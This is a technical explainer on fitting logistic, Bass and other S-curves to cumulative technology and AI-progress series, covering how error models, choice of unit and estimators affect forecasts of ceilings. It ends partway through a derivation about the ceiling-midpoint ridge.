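# Fitting S-curve models to cumulative technology and AI progress measures

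## S-curves and the measures they are fitted to

An S-curve rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. Many technologies have spread in roughly this way, and forecasters fit S-curves to technologies that are still growing to estimate when growth will slow and at what level it will stop. Fitting a curve means choosing the numbers in its equation so that it passes as close as possible to the observed points. People have long fitted S-curves to sales of household appliances and to the replacement of old materials by new ones. More recently, they have fitted them to measures of artificial intelligence, such as counts of papers and systems, test scores, and the length of the tasks that AI models can finish.

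S-curve fitting has a mixed record. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, gathered 120 historical growth series, from twelfth-century monasteries to mobile phones, and found that one type of S-curve explains nearly 95% of the variance across them. The fit is this good partly because Wagenvoort kept only series that had already run through the whole curve. Forecasts made partway up the curve are less reliable. Wagenvoort also notes that S-curves that fit the past very well have frequently failed to predict what came next. Some of these failures come from poor estimation, and others from the earlier choice of equation and measure.

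### The logistic curve

The simplest S-curve follows from one assumption: growth is proportional both to the level already reached and to the share of room still left below the ceiling. Write Q for the level, L for the ceiling and k for a constant growth rate. Then

dQ/dt = kQ(1 − Q/L)

Both factors suit a technology that spreads by example, because its growth depends on how many users can show it to others and how many non-users are left to win over. While Q is small, the bracket is close to 1 and Q grows exponentially at rate k. As Q nears L, the bracket shrinks toward zero, and so does growth.

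To get from this equation to a curve, look at the ratio Q/(L − Q), the level reached divided by the room left. The logarithm of that ratio changes at the rate

(dQ/dt)/Q + (dQ/dt)/(L − Q) = (dQ/dt) × L/[Q(L − Q)] = k

So the logarithm of the ratio rises along a straight line with slope k. Let t0 be the date at which the ratio equals 1, which is the date at which Q stands at half its ceiling. Then ln[Q/(L − Q)] = k(t − t0), and solving for Q gives the logistic curve:

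Q(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

The date t0 is the midpoint, where the curve also grows fastest. Take a technology with a ceiling of 1,000 users, a growth rate of 0.5 per year and a midpoint in 2020, and then change one number at a time:

| Year | L = 1,000, k = 0.5, t0 = 2020 | L raised to 2,000 | k raised to 1 | t0 moved to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 18 | 36 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 2016 | 119 | 238 | 18 | 18 |
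| 2020 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 119 |
| 2024 | 881 | 1,762 | 982 | 500 |
| 2028 | 982 | 1,964 | 1,000 | 881 |

Doubling L doubles every value on the curve. Raising k compresses the rise into fewer years around the same midpoint, and changing t0 shifts the curve in time without changing its shape. With a growth rate of k = 0.5, the number of users initially grows by a factor of about 1.65 each year. The time constant w = 1/k is then two years, and the rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4w, or just under nine years. At the midpoint, the technology gains kL/4 users a year, which is 125 when L is 1,000.

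The curve is also symmetric. In 2012 it is 18 users above zero, and in 2028 it is 18 users below the ceiling. The logistic curve is tempting to forecasters because its second half mirrors its first. But symmetry is a strong assumption that data from the first half of a series cannot confirm.

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised the logistic equation in the 1830s to model human population growth. He had read Thomas Malthus on exponential growth and added a term that slows growth as resources run short. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered the curve in 1920, also while studying populations. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches extended its use to technology by fitting S-curves to the spread of hybrid corn across American states.

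Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, applied the logistic curve to one technology replacing another, and reported that it fitted a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well. In their model, f is the new technology's share of the market, and the ratio f/(1 − f) grows exponentially. A share cannot exceed 100%, so if the new technology eventually takes the whole market, the ceiling is known in advance and only k and t0 have to be estimated. Few later users of the logistic curve have known the ceiling in advance.

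### The Bass model and two asymmetric curves

The logistic equation has an awkward feature at the start. If nobody has adopted, Q is zero, growth is zero, and nothing ever happens. Frank Bass removed the difficulty in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) (the journal printed two words of the title in the wrong order), where he modelled the first purchases of eleven consumer durables. In the Bass model,

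dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N)

Here N is the number of people who have adopted so far and m is the market size, the number who will ever adopt. The second bracket is the number of people who have yet to adopt, and the first is the rate at which each of them adopts. That rate is the sum of two terms. The innovation coefficient p is constant and represents outside influences such as advertising. The imitation coefficient q, multiplied by the fraction of the market that has already adopted, represents word of mouth. If p = 0, the equation reduces to the logistic one, with k = q and L = m. If q = 0, the curve is not S-shaped, because sales are highest on the first day and fall from then on.

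*The Bass Model*, a teaching note by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives values for a room temperature control unit of p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and m = 16 million. In the first year only the constant term applies, so a tenth of the market buys, which is 1.6 million units. Stepping the equation forward a year at a time gives sales of about 2.0, 2.4 and 2.5 million in the next three years, then 2.4 million in the fifth. Sales in the Bass model peak when a fraction 1/2 − p/(2q) of the market has adopted, which is about 38% for this product. The peak always comes before the halfway point, though often not by much. With p near 0.03 and q near 0.38, averages from past studies of consumer products, it comes at 46%.

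Lilien and colleagues point out that the model assumes a constant market size, no repeat purchases, and a population in which anyone can influence anyone else. The first assumption is the doubtful one for a product that changes as fast as an AI chatbot, because people who had no use for one version may find the next one useful.

Two other equations relax the symmetry of the logistic curve. The Gompertz curve, Q(t) = L exp(−exp(−k(t − t0))), goes back to Benjamin Gompertz's 1825 work on human mortality. It grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling and slows down more gradually than it speeds up. The Bertalanffy-Richards curve replaces (1 − Q/L) in the logistic equation with (1 − (Q/L)^β), and the extra parameter β sets where growth peaks. It matches the logistic curve at β = 1 and, after k is rescaled, approaches the Gompertz curve as β approaches zero. In Wagenvoort's 120 series, predictions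 were best with a β of about 2/3, which puts the fastest growth at 46% of the ceiling.

These differences look small on a chart but matter a good deal in a forecast. If growth has just peaked and the level stands at 100, the logistic curve implies a ceiling of 200, the Bertalanffy-Richards curve with β = 2/3 a ceiling of about 215, and the Gompertz curve a ceiling of about 272. Wagenvoort surveys many studies that compare the logistic and Gompertz curves on real data, and neither consistently fits better. For example, the logistic curve fits American mobile phones and tractors better, while the Gompertz curve fits Dutch cars better.

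### Which series have a ceiling

Each of these equations contains a ceiling, so fitting software will return a value for it even if the measured quantity has none. Before fitting a curve, it helps to ask what could stop the series from growing. Measures of AI progress fall into four kinds, and the answer differs for each.

Counts of adopters have a real ceiling. The number of people who have ever used an AI chatbot cannot exceed the population, and the number of firms that use AI cannot exceed the total number of firms. Bass built his model for this kind of series. The m in the equation is the number who will eventually adopt, which may be much lower than this ceiling, and falling prices or better products can raise it during the period being fitted. The ceiling applies only to the number of adopters. Messages sent, computing power used and money spent can keep rising after the last new user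 has signed up.

Running totals of papers or AI systems have no known ceiling. A running total, or cumulative series, levels off only when its increments, the yearly additions, fall to zero. Fitting a logistic curve to the total number of AI papers therefore implies that yearly output will peak at the curve's midpoint and then shrink toward zero as fast as it grew. That may well happen for papers on one technique, since researchers abandon techniques, but for a whole field it would mean that people stop writing about it. Forecasters sometimes fit the total without realizing that it implies this decline, which they would never predict for next decade's papers.

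Scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, have a ceiling set by the scale. No model can score above 100%, and the practical limit is a little lower if some of the official answers are wrong. When a score flattens at 97%, the test has run out of questions the model cannot answer, so the plateau is not evidence that the model's ability has stopped growing. Scores can also miss progress at the bottom of the scale, since a model may improve a great deal before it answers its first question correctly. The fitted ceiling adds no information for a forecaster because it was known in advance, but the midpoint and growth rate can still help predict when a particular test will stop separating good models from better ones.

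Open-ended indexes have no maximum built into their scale and no known real-world ceiling. The best-known example is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the human working time of tasks that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Another example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The time horizon has no built-in maximum because tasks can take a person a minute, a month or a lifetime, although the longest tasks in METR's collection limit what METR can measure at a given time. Physical or economic limits may exist at higher levels, but nobody has an independent estimate of where they lie, so anyone fitting an S-curve to such an index has to estimate the ceiling from the bend in the data alone.

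### Why almost any curve fits a running total

People usually report how well a curve fits with R², which compares the curve with a flat line drawn at the average of the data. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the curve's squared error to the flat line's, where squared error is the sum of the squared distances from the data points. A value of 1 means a perfect fit. A flat line is a very poor description of a series that can only rise, so any curve that starts low and ends high will fit far better and get a high R².

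A logistic curve can fit a running total with a high R² and still forecast badly. In an invented example, a field publishes exactly 100 papers a year for twenty years, so its running total is a straight line from 100 to 2,000. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 2,100, a growth rate of 0.23 and a midpoint halfway through the period fits this line with an R² of 0.992, and the best-fitting logistic curve would fit at least as well. But the curve puts the field within 100 papers of its final total, and it predicts about 40 papers for the twenty-first year, when the field will publish another 100. The error is easier to see in the yearly increments, because the curve's increments rise to 121 and then fall, while the true ones stay at 100.

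Accumulation can create the appearance of a pattern even in a series that does not rise steadily. A random walk is a running total of random steps, up or down, with no trend. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that fitting a straight line in time to a random walk gives an R² of around 0.44, however long the series, and that the usual tests for a trend are strongly biased toward finding one. It is therefore unsurprising that a running total of steps that only go up gives an R² of 0.99.

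Even when the data are S-shaped, R² is poor at telling one S-curve from another. Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, generated noisy data from a known S-curve, a relative of the logistic with time on a logarithmic scale. They produced 2,000 data sets of 26 points at each of six noise levels and fitted nine S-shaped equations to every data set. With fairly low noise, the average adjusted R² (a version with a small penalty for extra parameters) was 0.99998 for the true equation and 0.9996 for the ordinary logistic curve, which was the wrong equation. Most readers would call both perfect, but a standard measure of statistical evidence favored the true equation by sixteen orders of magnitude. Choosing the equation with the highest adjusted R² picked the true one in 43% of the data sets. The corrected Akaike information criterion,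 which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, picked it in 82%. Even at the highest noise level, the average adjusted R² stayed above 0.99 for both the right and wrong equations.

That makes it risky to infer a cause from a good fit. *Faster is More Different* (2013), a paper on the mathematics of diffusion, fits S-curves to the cumulative number of publications about the diffusion of innovations, sampled every four years from 1940 to 1996. The paper's own formula had half the sum of squared errors of either the logistic curve or the error function, another S-curve. The paper calls the attempt "quite cavalier", but takes the excellent fit to suggest that researchers in this field are relatively open-minded and that geography hardly restricts their communication. The smaller error is some evidence for the paper's formula over the other two, but very weak evidence that researchers are open-minded,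 because many smooth curves would have passed close to the same points. The literature also kept growing after 1996.

Fitting a curve to a running total also makes the error bars unreliable. Least-squares fitting assumes that the errors at each point are independent, but in a running total, a miscount in the third year is still present in every later year. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, measured the consequences for epidemics, where fitting to running totals is also common. They simulated 39-week outbreaks, 500 at each of three levels of measurement noise, and fitted a standard epidemic model once to the weekly cases and once to the running total. They used each fit to estimate the basic reproduction number, the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. Both fits were about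 right on average, but the 99% confidence intervals from the running totals contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

Published estimates show the same false precision. The review *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compared estimates of the reproduction number for the three worst-hit countries and found that the typical confidence interval was about 85% narrower when modellers used cumulative counts. The comparison is small, eleven estimates against five, but the difference is in the direction expected from the simulations.

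King and colleagues conclude that modellers should fit the raw counts and "never" the accumulated ones. S-curve models can be fitted this way without changing the theory. The Bass equation already gives the number of new adopters in a year as a function of the total so far, so modellers can fit it to the yearly increments and use the total as an input. The fit looks worse, because increments are jagged and R² drops, but the forecaster can see whether the data contain a slowdown to fit. The yearly increments of a logistic curve form a symmetric hump. If the observed increments are still climbing, the series has not passed its midpoint, and any estimated ceiling comes more from the equation than from the data.

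### How the unit changes the shape

Unlike adopters and papers, capability has no natural unit, and its progress can look straight, exponential or S-shaped depending on the unit chosen.

Imagine an AI system whose time horizon doubles every year, starting at one minute. Imagine also a benchmark made up entirely of tasks that take a person 16 minutes, and suppose that the system's odds of success on a task equal its time horizon divided by the length of the task. (METR's own model of success has a similar form.) The same eight years of progress then look like this:

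| Year | Time horizon in minutes | Doublings since the start | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 64 | 6 | 80% |
| 8 | 256 | 8 | 94% |

The growth is exponential when measured in minutes and linear when measured in doublings. The score on the 16-minute tasks follows a logistic curve exactly, with a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint in year 4 and a growth rate of 0.69. Someone who saw only the scores might well conclude in year 8 that progress was nearly over, when in fact the tasks had just become too easy for the system. A second benchmark with 256-minute tasks would reach its midpoint in year 8, when its scores would be rising fastest.

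Changing a measure's scale preserves the ranking of models and any complete halt in progress, but it may not preserve the features that S-curve fits are meant to estimate, such as the midpoint. On a linear axis, a logistic curve speeds up until its midpoint, t0, and slows down afterwards. On a logarithmic axis, its slope is k(1 − Q/L), which falls from the start, so the curve has no inflection point. An S-curve fitted to the time horizon in minutes is therefore a different hypothesis about AI from one fitted to its logarithm, even though both use the same data.

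It is disputed whether AI capability should be plotted in minutes of human work or in doublings of those minutes. Minutes are appealing because employers pay for labour by the hour, but they can give odd results. METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. Measured in minutes, that increase was larger than all the progress in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was about 1.3, compared with about eight between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5. Doublings seem more sensible, and they have some support from research on human test-takers, where in a common model the time a person needs rises exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. But the argument for doublings is mostly intuitive, and someone who thinks that economic value tracks task length has a fair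 reason to use minutes.

For adoption, the equation determines the unit. The Bass model describes people who influence other people, so its N has to be a number of people, and fitting the same equation to the logarithm of N would make no sense. Nobody has a comparable account of why capability, in any particular unit, should grow in proportion to both the level reached and the room left for growth. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to a capability measure should therefore at least repeat the fit in another defensible unit, to see how far the estimated slowdown moves.

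## Fitting one logistic or Bass curve

Suppose a new product has 100, 180, 300, 450, 600 and 720 users at the end of its first six years. A forecaster should first plot both this running total and its yearly increments, which are 80, 120, 150, 150 and 120. The increments are largest just before and just after the end of year 4, when the total is 450. Since a logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, a first guess at the ceiling is 900. This guess is exactly right because these invented figures follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 900, a midpoint in year 4 and a growth rate of 0.69. Real data contain errors, so the estimated ceiling depends on what the forecaster assumes about them.

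### The Fisher-Pry transform

The Fisher-Pry transform turns a logistic curve into a straight line. For each observation Y, compute

f = −ln(L/Y − 1)

which equals ln[Y/(L − Y)]. If L is known, an ordinary regression of f on time gives the other two parameters. The slope is k, and the date at which the line crosses zero is t0.

The transform also gives a visual check on the ceiling. Here it is for the invented product with three different values of L:

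| Year | Users | f with L = 750 | f with L = 900 | f with L = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −1.87 | −2.08 | −2.40 |
| 2 | 180 | −1.15 | −1.39 | −1.73 |
| 3 | 300 | −0.41 | −0.69 | −1.10 |
| 4 | 450 | 0.41 | 0.00 | −0.51 |
| 5 | 600 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 720 | 3.18 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

With the correct ceiling, f rises by 0.69 every year. The line bends upward if the assumed ceiling is too low and downward if it is too high, which Wagenvoort proves for any logistic curve. But in the first three years all three columns are close to straight, so no one could tell from those years alone which ceiling is correct. At that stage a wrong ceiling mostly moves the estimated midpoint, by ln(assumed L/true L)/k years. For this product, doubling the ceiling would delay the estimated midpoint by one year and leave the early fit almost unchanged.

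The transform greatly magnifies small errors near the top of the curve. With L = 900, a count of 890 gives f = 4.5 and a count of 895 gives f = 5.2, a difference equal to a year of growth. The transform is undefined for observations above the assumed ceiling.

Growth may not follow a logistic curve even when the ceiling is well chosen. The textbook chapter *Growth Models* draws several curves for the share of American households with a television, all with an assumed ceiling of 99% and all passing through 9% in 1950 and 85% in 1959. The logistic curve gives 38% for 1954. Another curve, which grows fastest at the start and then keeps slowing, gives 60% and, according to the chapter, fits the actual data excellently. It has the same shape as a Bass curve with no imitation (q = 0). A forecaster who plotted f for the years in between would have seen the points depart from the straight line.

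### Searching for an unknown ceiling

When L is unknown, the simplest method is to try many values, transforming the data and fitting the line for each, and keep the L with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Wagenvoort searches between 0.1% above the largest observation and a generous upper limit, which in simulations was 100 times the true ceiling. If the best L is at the upper limit, the search has found no ceiling, and the forecaster should report that instead of the number. Changing L also changes the scale of f, so the sums for different candidates are not strictly comparable. A full likelihood corrects for this by adding the sum of ln[L/(Y(L − Y))] over all observations.

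The more common method is nonlinear least squares, which leaves the data as they are and adjusts L, k and t0 together to minimize the sum of squared differences between data and curve. Linear regression has a formula for the best coefficients, but this problem has none, so software improves a starting guess step by step. The usual algorithm is called Levenberg-Marquardt:

1. Choose starting values for the parameters and compute the residuals, the differences between the data and the curve.
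2. For each parameter, compute how much the curve would move at every date if the parameter rose slightly. These sensitivities form a matrix J, with a row for each date and a column for each parameter.
3. Regress the residuals r on the sensitivities to find the step δ that should remove most of the error. The equation is (JᵀJ + λD)δ = Jᵀr, where D contains the diagonal of JᵀJ and λ is a damping factor that shortens the step.
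4. Recompute the sum of squares at the new parameters. If it has fallen, accept the step and reduce λ, often by a factor of ten. If it has risen, go back, increase λ and try a shorter step.
5. Stop when the parameters and the sum of squares barely change.

The damping matters because the regression in the third step assumes that the curve changes linearly with its parameters, which is only true for small changes. When λ is near zero, the algorithm takes the full regression step, which is fast close to the answer. A large λ makes it take a short step downhill instead, which is safer but slower.

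For example, suppose someone recorded 130 users in the first year instead of 100. The fit starts from L = 900, k = 0.69 and t0 = 4, where the only nonzero residual is 30 and the sum of squares is therefore 900. It uses almost no damping and adjusts ln L instead of L to keep the ceiling positive. The first step raises the ceiling to 957 and cuts the sum to 523. The second raises it to 967 and cuts the sum to 492, and later steps change almost nothing.

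A good starting value for L is twice the total at which the plotted increments peak, and the slope and zero crossing of the Fisher-Pry line give starting values for k and t0. If the increments have not peaked, it helps to run the fit from several starting ceilings, for example 1.2, 2, 5 and 20 times the latest total. The algorithm can stop at parameters that fit better than nearby values but are not the best overall, and agreement between different starts is some protection against that. For some series no best fit exists. If the data are close to exponential, the sum of squares may keep falling as L grows without limit, and the software either stops at an arbitrary huge ceiling or reports that it failed to converge.

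### Which errors to minimize

A least-squares fit depends on how errors are measured. Fitting the levels, meaning the running totals themselves, gives a miss of 30 users the same weight in every year. That makes sense if errors are about the same size each year, as with surveys that sample the same number of people each time. But errors often grow with the quantity being measured. In the invented series, a 5% error is 5 users in the first year and 36 in the last, and after squaring, the later error counts about fifty times as much. The largest, most recent values then mostly determine the fit.

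Fitting the logarithms of the data gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. This suits quantities that people estimate to within a multiplicative factor, such as the computing power used to train a model, but it also gives a small, badly measured early value as much influence as a recent one. The choice between levels and logarithms also matters in fits to METR's time horizons.

Neither fit accounts for errors that carry over from year to year in a running total. Subtracting each total from the next removes these errors, because a constant error is the same in both totals and cancels.

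The miscounted first year shows how much the decision can matter. In one version of the example, the forecaster later corrects the method, so only the first total is 30 too high. In another, the 30 phantom users stay in the database and every later total contains them. Least-squares fits then give these final totals, rounded to the nearest ten:

| Data | Fit to levels | Fit to logarithms | Fit to increments | True final total |
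|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| First total 30 too high, the rest correct | 970 | 1,180 | 850 | 900 |
| Every total 30 too high | 970 | 1,010 | 930 | 930 |

(For the increments, the final total is the latest observed total plus all the growth that the fitted curve still predicts.)

In the second row, one wrong number out of six moves the forecast by 50 to 280 users, depending on the error model. The fit to logarithms does worst because recording 130 instead of 100 is a 30% error, which counts as much as an error of more than 200 users in year 6. This fit also moves the midpoint from year 4 to year 5. The fit to increments undershoots because the first increment is now 50 instead of 80, which makes the rise look steeper than it was. In the third row, the increments are all correct, so the fit to increments recovers the curve exactly, while the other two still overshoot.

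Increments are usually better for counts of papers, systems or new customers, because each year is counted separately and errors accumulate in the total. However, an isolated error in one total distorts two neighbouring increments in opposite directions. When a survey measures the share of users afresh each year, the total is observed directly and its errors do not carry over, so differencing would only add noise. The random variation in small yearly counts grows with the count. Poisson regression, or the more flexible negative binomial regression, allows for this and can use the same S-curve.

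Choosing the wrong error model can also make the estimates far less stable. Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 logistic series whose errors had a constant size after the Fisher-Pry transform, and fitted them when only 5% of the ceiling had been reached. Minimizing errors in the transformed data gave ceiling estimates that were too low but consistent, with the middle half between 0.2 and 0.55 times the true value. Least squares on the untransformed levels of the same series gave estimates with the middle half between 0.2 and 20 times the true value.

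A plot of residuals against time helps in choosing how to treat the errors. If the residuals spread out as the series grows, it is appropriate to fit the logarithm of the data or weight the observations. If the data stay above the curve for several years and then below it for several more, either the errors are correlated from year to year or the curve has the wrong shape.

### Putting an interval around the ceiling

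Most software computes standard errors from J, the matrix of sensitivities in the final step of the algorithm. The estimated variances are the diagonal of s²(JᵀJ)⁻¹, where s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by the number of observations minus the number of parameters. For the fit to levels with one bad first total, this gives a standard error of about 75 on a ceiling of 970. With six observations and three parameters, there are three degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors each way, from about 730 to 1,200. The familiar multiplier of 1.96 would give a narrower interval, from about 820 to 1,120.

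Even the wider interval assumes that the errors are independent and that the curve responds almost linearly to its parameters. The second assumption tends to fail for the ceiling, L, because each further increase in L changes the fit less. The data may rule out a ceiling of 700 firmly and one of 1,500 only weakly, but the standard interval is symmetric and misses this difference. A profile interval handles this better. To compute it, the forecaster fixes L at a series of values, refits k and t0 for each, and keeps every L for which the fit is not significantly worse than the best one. If the sum of squares levels off before the fit becomes significantly worse, the interval has no upper end, which is more useful than a misleadingly precise limit.

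Another option is the parametric bootstrap, which creates perhaps 1,000 artificial series by adding random errors to the fitted curve, refits the model to each series, and reports the spread of the estimates. The artificial errors must resemble the real ones. For a running total, this means simulating errors in the increments and summing them, because independent errors in the totals would again make the estimates look more precise than they are. The bootstrap can also reveal bias in the estimated ceiling, which is severe when the data cover little of the curve.

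### The Bass curve in closed form

Solving the Bass equation with no adopters at launch gives the total at any time t after launch:

N(t) = m(1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)exp(−(p + q)t))

In the Bass model, new adoption peaks at time ln(q/p)/(p + q), at a rate of m(p + q)²/(4q). With the typical values p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the peak comes about 6.2 years after launch, when 46% of the market has adopted and the adoption rate is 11% of the market per year. Cumulative adoption is 3.6% after one year, 33% after five and 81% after ten.

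This formula is a logistic curve in disguise. Let

u(t) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)exp(−(p + q)t))

which is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of p + q and a midpoint at the Bass peak. From this definition, exp(−(p + q)t) × u = (p/q)(1 − u). Substituting into the Bass formula gives

N(t) = m(1 + p/q)u(t) − mp/q

A Bass curve is a logistic curve with growth rate p + q and ceiling m(1 + p/q), shifted down by mp/q so that it starts at zero on launch day. In the example, the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1.079m and is shifted down by 0.079m.

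The shift is constant, so it disappears from the increments. The yearly increments of any Bass curve are therefore exactly those of a logistic curve, and data on increments alone cannot show which model is right. The launch date distinguishes them. A logistic fit gives a growth rate and a midpoint, and the time from launch to midpoint then determines how the growth rate divides into p and q. If we keep the example's increments but assume the product was launched a year earlier, p falls from 0.030 to 0.020, while q rises only to 0.39 and m by 2.5%.

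For generative AI, one forecaster may count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and another from the text and image generators that preceded it. Their forecasts may be nearly identical, but their values for the innovation coefficient, p, will differ, so p is an unreliable measure of how receptive people were to the technology.

### Three ways to estimate p, q and m

Bass (1969) estimated the model by ordinary regression. Multiplying out his equation gives sales in a period, S, as a quadratic function of the total at the end of the period before, N:

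S = a + bN + cN²

where a = pm, b = q − p and c = −q/m. Regress S on N and N², then recover the parameters:

m = (−b − √(b² − 4ac)) / (2c), p = a/m, q = −cm

The coefficient c must be negative. If it is positive, sales are speeding up with no sign of a limit, and the formula gives no meaningful market size.

The online tutorial *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* applies a version of this regression to quarterly iPhone sales from 2007 to early 2016, with cumulative sales measured at the end of the same quarter. With sales in millions, the coefficients are a = 3.70, b = 0.113 and c = −0.0000551, and the R² is 0.87. They imply a market of m = 2,084 million phones, p = 0.0018 and q = 0.115 per quarter, and a sales peak after about 36 quarters, almost exactly when the data end. But Apple had shipped three billion iPhones by 2025. Many of those replaced older iPhones, and the Bass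 model excludes replacements, so the fitted m has no clear meaning.

The regression is easy to run and does not need a launch date. Lilien and colleagues note that four observations of the running total are enough. But N and N² rise together, so with few observations the regression cannot separate their effects well and may give coefficients with the wrong sign. It also provides no direct standard errors for p, q and m, which are nonlinear functions of a, b and c. Finally, it treats adoption as happening in yearly jumps. In the example with p = 0.03, the true curve reaches 3.6% of the market in the first year, because early adopters recruit others before the year is over. With the same p, the regression equation gives only 3.0%, so it overstates p even when the data are perfect.

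Schmittlein and Mahajan (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance*, removed the yearly jumps by using the closed-form curve to compute the probability that a person adopts within each interval. They then chose the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. On eight innovations, their method fitted better than the regression and gave better forecasts one period ahead. Its standard errors assume that people's adoption times are independent draws from the curve. This is an odd assumption for a model of word of mouth, and it makes random sampling the only source of error. Among a million adopters, sampling alone would move a total by roughly 0.1%, while a price cut or a recession can easily move it by several percent.

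Srinivasan and Mason (1986), in *Nonlinear Least Squares Estimation of New Product Diffusion Models*, made this objection and found that maximum likelihood seriously understates the standard errors. Their alternative is to fit the increments of the closed-form curve by least squares:

S(t) = N(t) − N(t − 1) + error

The error term can then account for the effects of everything the model leaves out, including advertising and prices. Fit and forecasting accuracy were roughly the same as with maximum likelihood, so the main improvement was in the standard errors. The method became the usual one in diffusion research.

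The choice of estimator makes a visible difference on real data. Liu (2002), in *Statistical Model for the Diffusion of Innovation and Its Applications*, fitted IBM's first generation of mainframe computers in several ways, with these results (standard errors in brackets):

| Method | p | q | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bass's regression | 0.039 | 0.56 | 15,799 |
| Least squares on increments | 0.015 (0.001) | 0.66 (0.02) | 15,682 (292) |
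| Least squares on the running total | 0.015 (0.001) | 0.63 (0.01) | 15,861 (44) |

All three methods give market sizes within about 1% of each other, as expected when the data cover a product's whole life cycle. The regression's p is more than twice as large as the others, and yearly jumps would shift it in that direction. The standard error of m is almost seven times smaller on the running total than on the increments. Liu gained no new information about the computers by adding up the sales, so the smaller standard error is best read as another case of false precision.

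The standard errors from increments are probably too small, too. Boswijk and Franses (2005), in *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model*, tested Bass's regression and the Srinivasan-Mason method in simulations where adoption could drift away from its expected path and gradually return. Both methods seriously overstated the precision of their estimates, some of which were substantially biased. The usual t-statistics did not follow a t-distribution, so the standard significance tests do not apply. Boswijk and Franses add the previous period's sales to the regression and let the size of the errors vary over the life cycle. An earlier version of the paper, *The Econometrics Of The Bass Diffusion Model* (2002), explains that the size should vary because the total is less uncertain near the start and near saturation than in between.

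More sophisticated ways of estimating the Bass curve have not clearly improved its forecasts. Franses (2003), in *On the Bass diffusion theory, empirical models and out-of-sample forecasting*, held back the last two observations of twelve series, including hybrid corn, colour televisions and medical scanners. One period ahead, the Srinivasan-Mason method was more accurate than Bass's regression for eight of the twelve series, but two periods ahead it was more accurate for only five. Adding the previous period's sales to the regression gave the best average rank one period ahead but did not help at two. The sample is small and two periods is a short test for a model meant to forecast a ceiling years away, but the results give little reason to expect a more sophisticated estimator to make up for weak data.

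A sensible default is to fit the increments by nonlinear least squares, repeat the fit with the simple regression, and bootstrap the intervals with errors that persist from one period to the next. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) describes a tendency for the estimated ceiling to lie close to the last observed total, which none of these steps removes.

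### What AI adoption data can support

A published Bass coefficient for AI can be less reliable than it looks. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) gives an imitation coefficient of q = 0.8 for voice and AI input, calls it extraordinarily high, and uses it to predict rapid adoption by individual users. The figure comes from a 2022 paper, so it can hardly reflect the spread of ChatGPT, which was released at the end of November 2022. It is also hard to interpret without p (the innovation coefficient), m (the eventual number of adopters) and the unit of time. If q is per year and p is 0.03, adoption would take about five years to rise from 10% to 90% of m. That is fast for a household appliance, but some groups have adopted generative AI faster.

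*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed students at a liberal arts college in fall 2024 and asked when they had started using AI for academic work. The share who had started rose from 9% before spring 2023 to about 21%, 37%, 57% and 83% over the next four semesters. The semester increases were about 11, 16, 20 and 26 percentage points, and were still growing when the survey ended.

Bass's regression on these four increments gives an m more than three times the number of students. The arithmetic is correct, but growth had slowed too little to estimate a ceiling from the data, even though 83% of the students had already adopted. If the forecaster fixes the ceiling at 100% and uses the Fisher-Pry transform, the points lie fairly close to a line, with a growth rate of 0.93 per semester and a midpoint between fall 2023 and spring 2024. The estimate is usable, though it relies on the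 assumed ceiling.

The survey's design may also have made growth look later than it was. It counts only students who were still using AI in fall 2024 as adopters, so the early totals omit anyone who tried it in early 2023 and later stopped. Students reported the dates from memory, and the gap from spring to fall is longer than the one from fall to spring.

Adoption in the wider population has been slower. *Generative AI in Higher Education* cites an estimate that 45% of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported adoption in the United States at 62% in May 2026, after a steady rise. The two figures may not be comparable because survey questions differ. If they are, a logistic curve with any ceiling above 62% can pass exactly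 through both. Adoption would reach about 69% by May 2028 with a ceiling of 70%, compared with 80% with a ceiling of 100%, in which case it would keep growing for years afterward.

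## How much of the curve must be observed to estimate its ceiling

An estimated ceiling becomes fairly reliable once the data have clearly passed the curve's midpoint. Well before then, the estimate is close to a guess, even when the curve fits the data perfectly, because curves with low and high ceilings look almost the same early on.

### The ridge between ceiling and midpoint

A logistic curve starts out as an exponential one. Let E(t) = L exp(−k·t0) exp(kt), which is exponential growth at rate k with no ceiling. In terms of E, the logistic formula becomes

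Q(t) = E(t) / (1 + E(t)/L)

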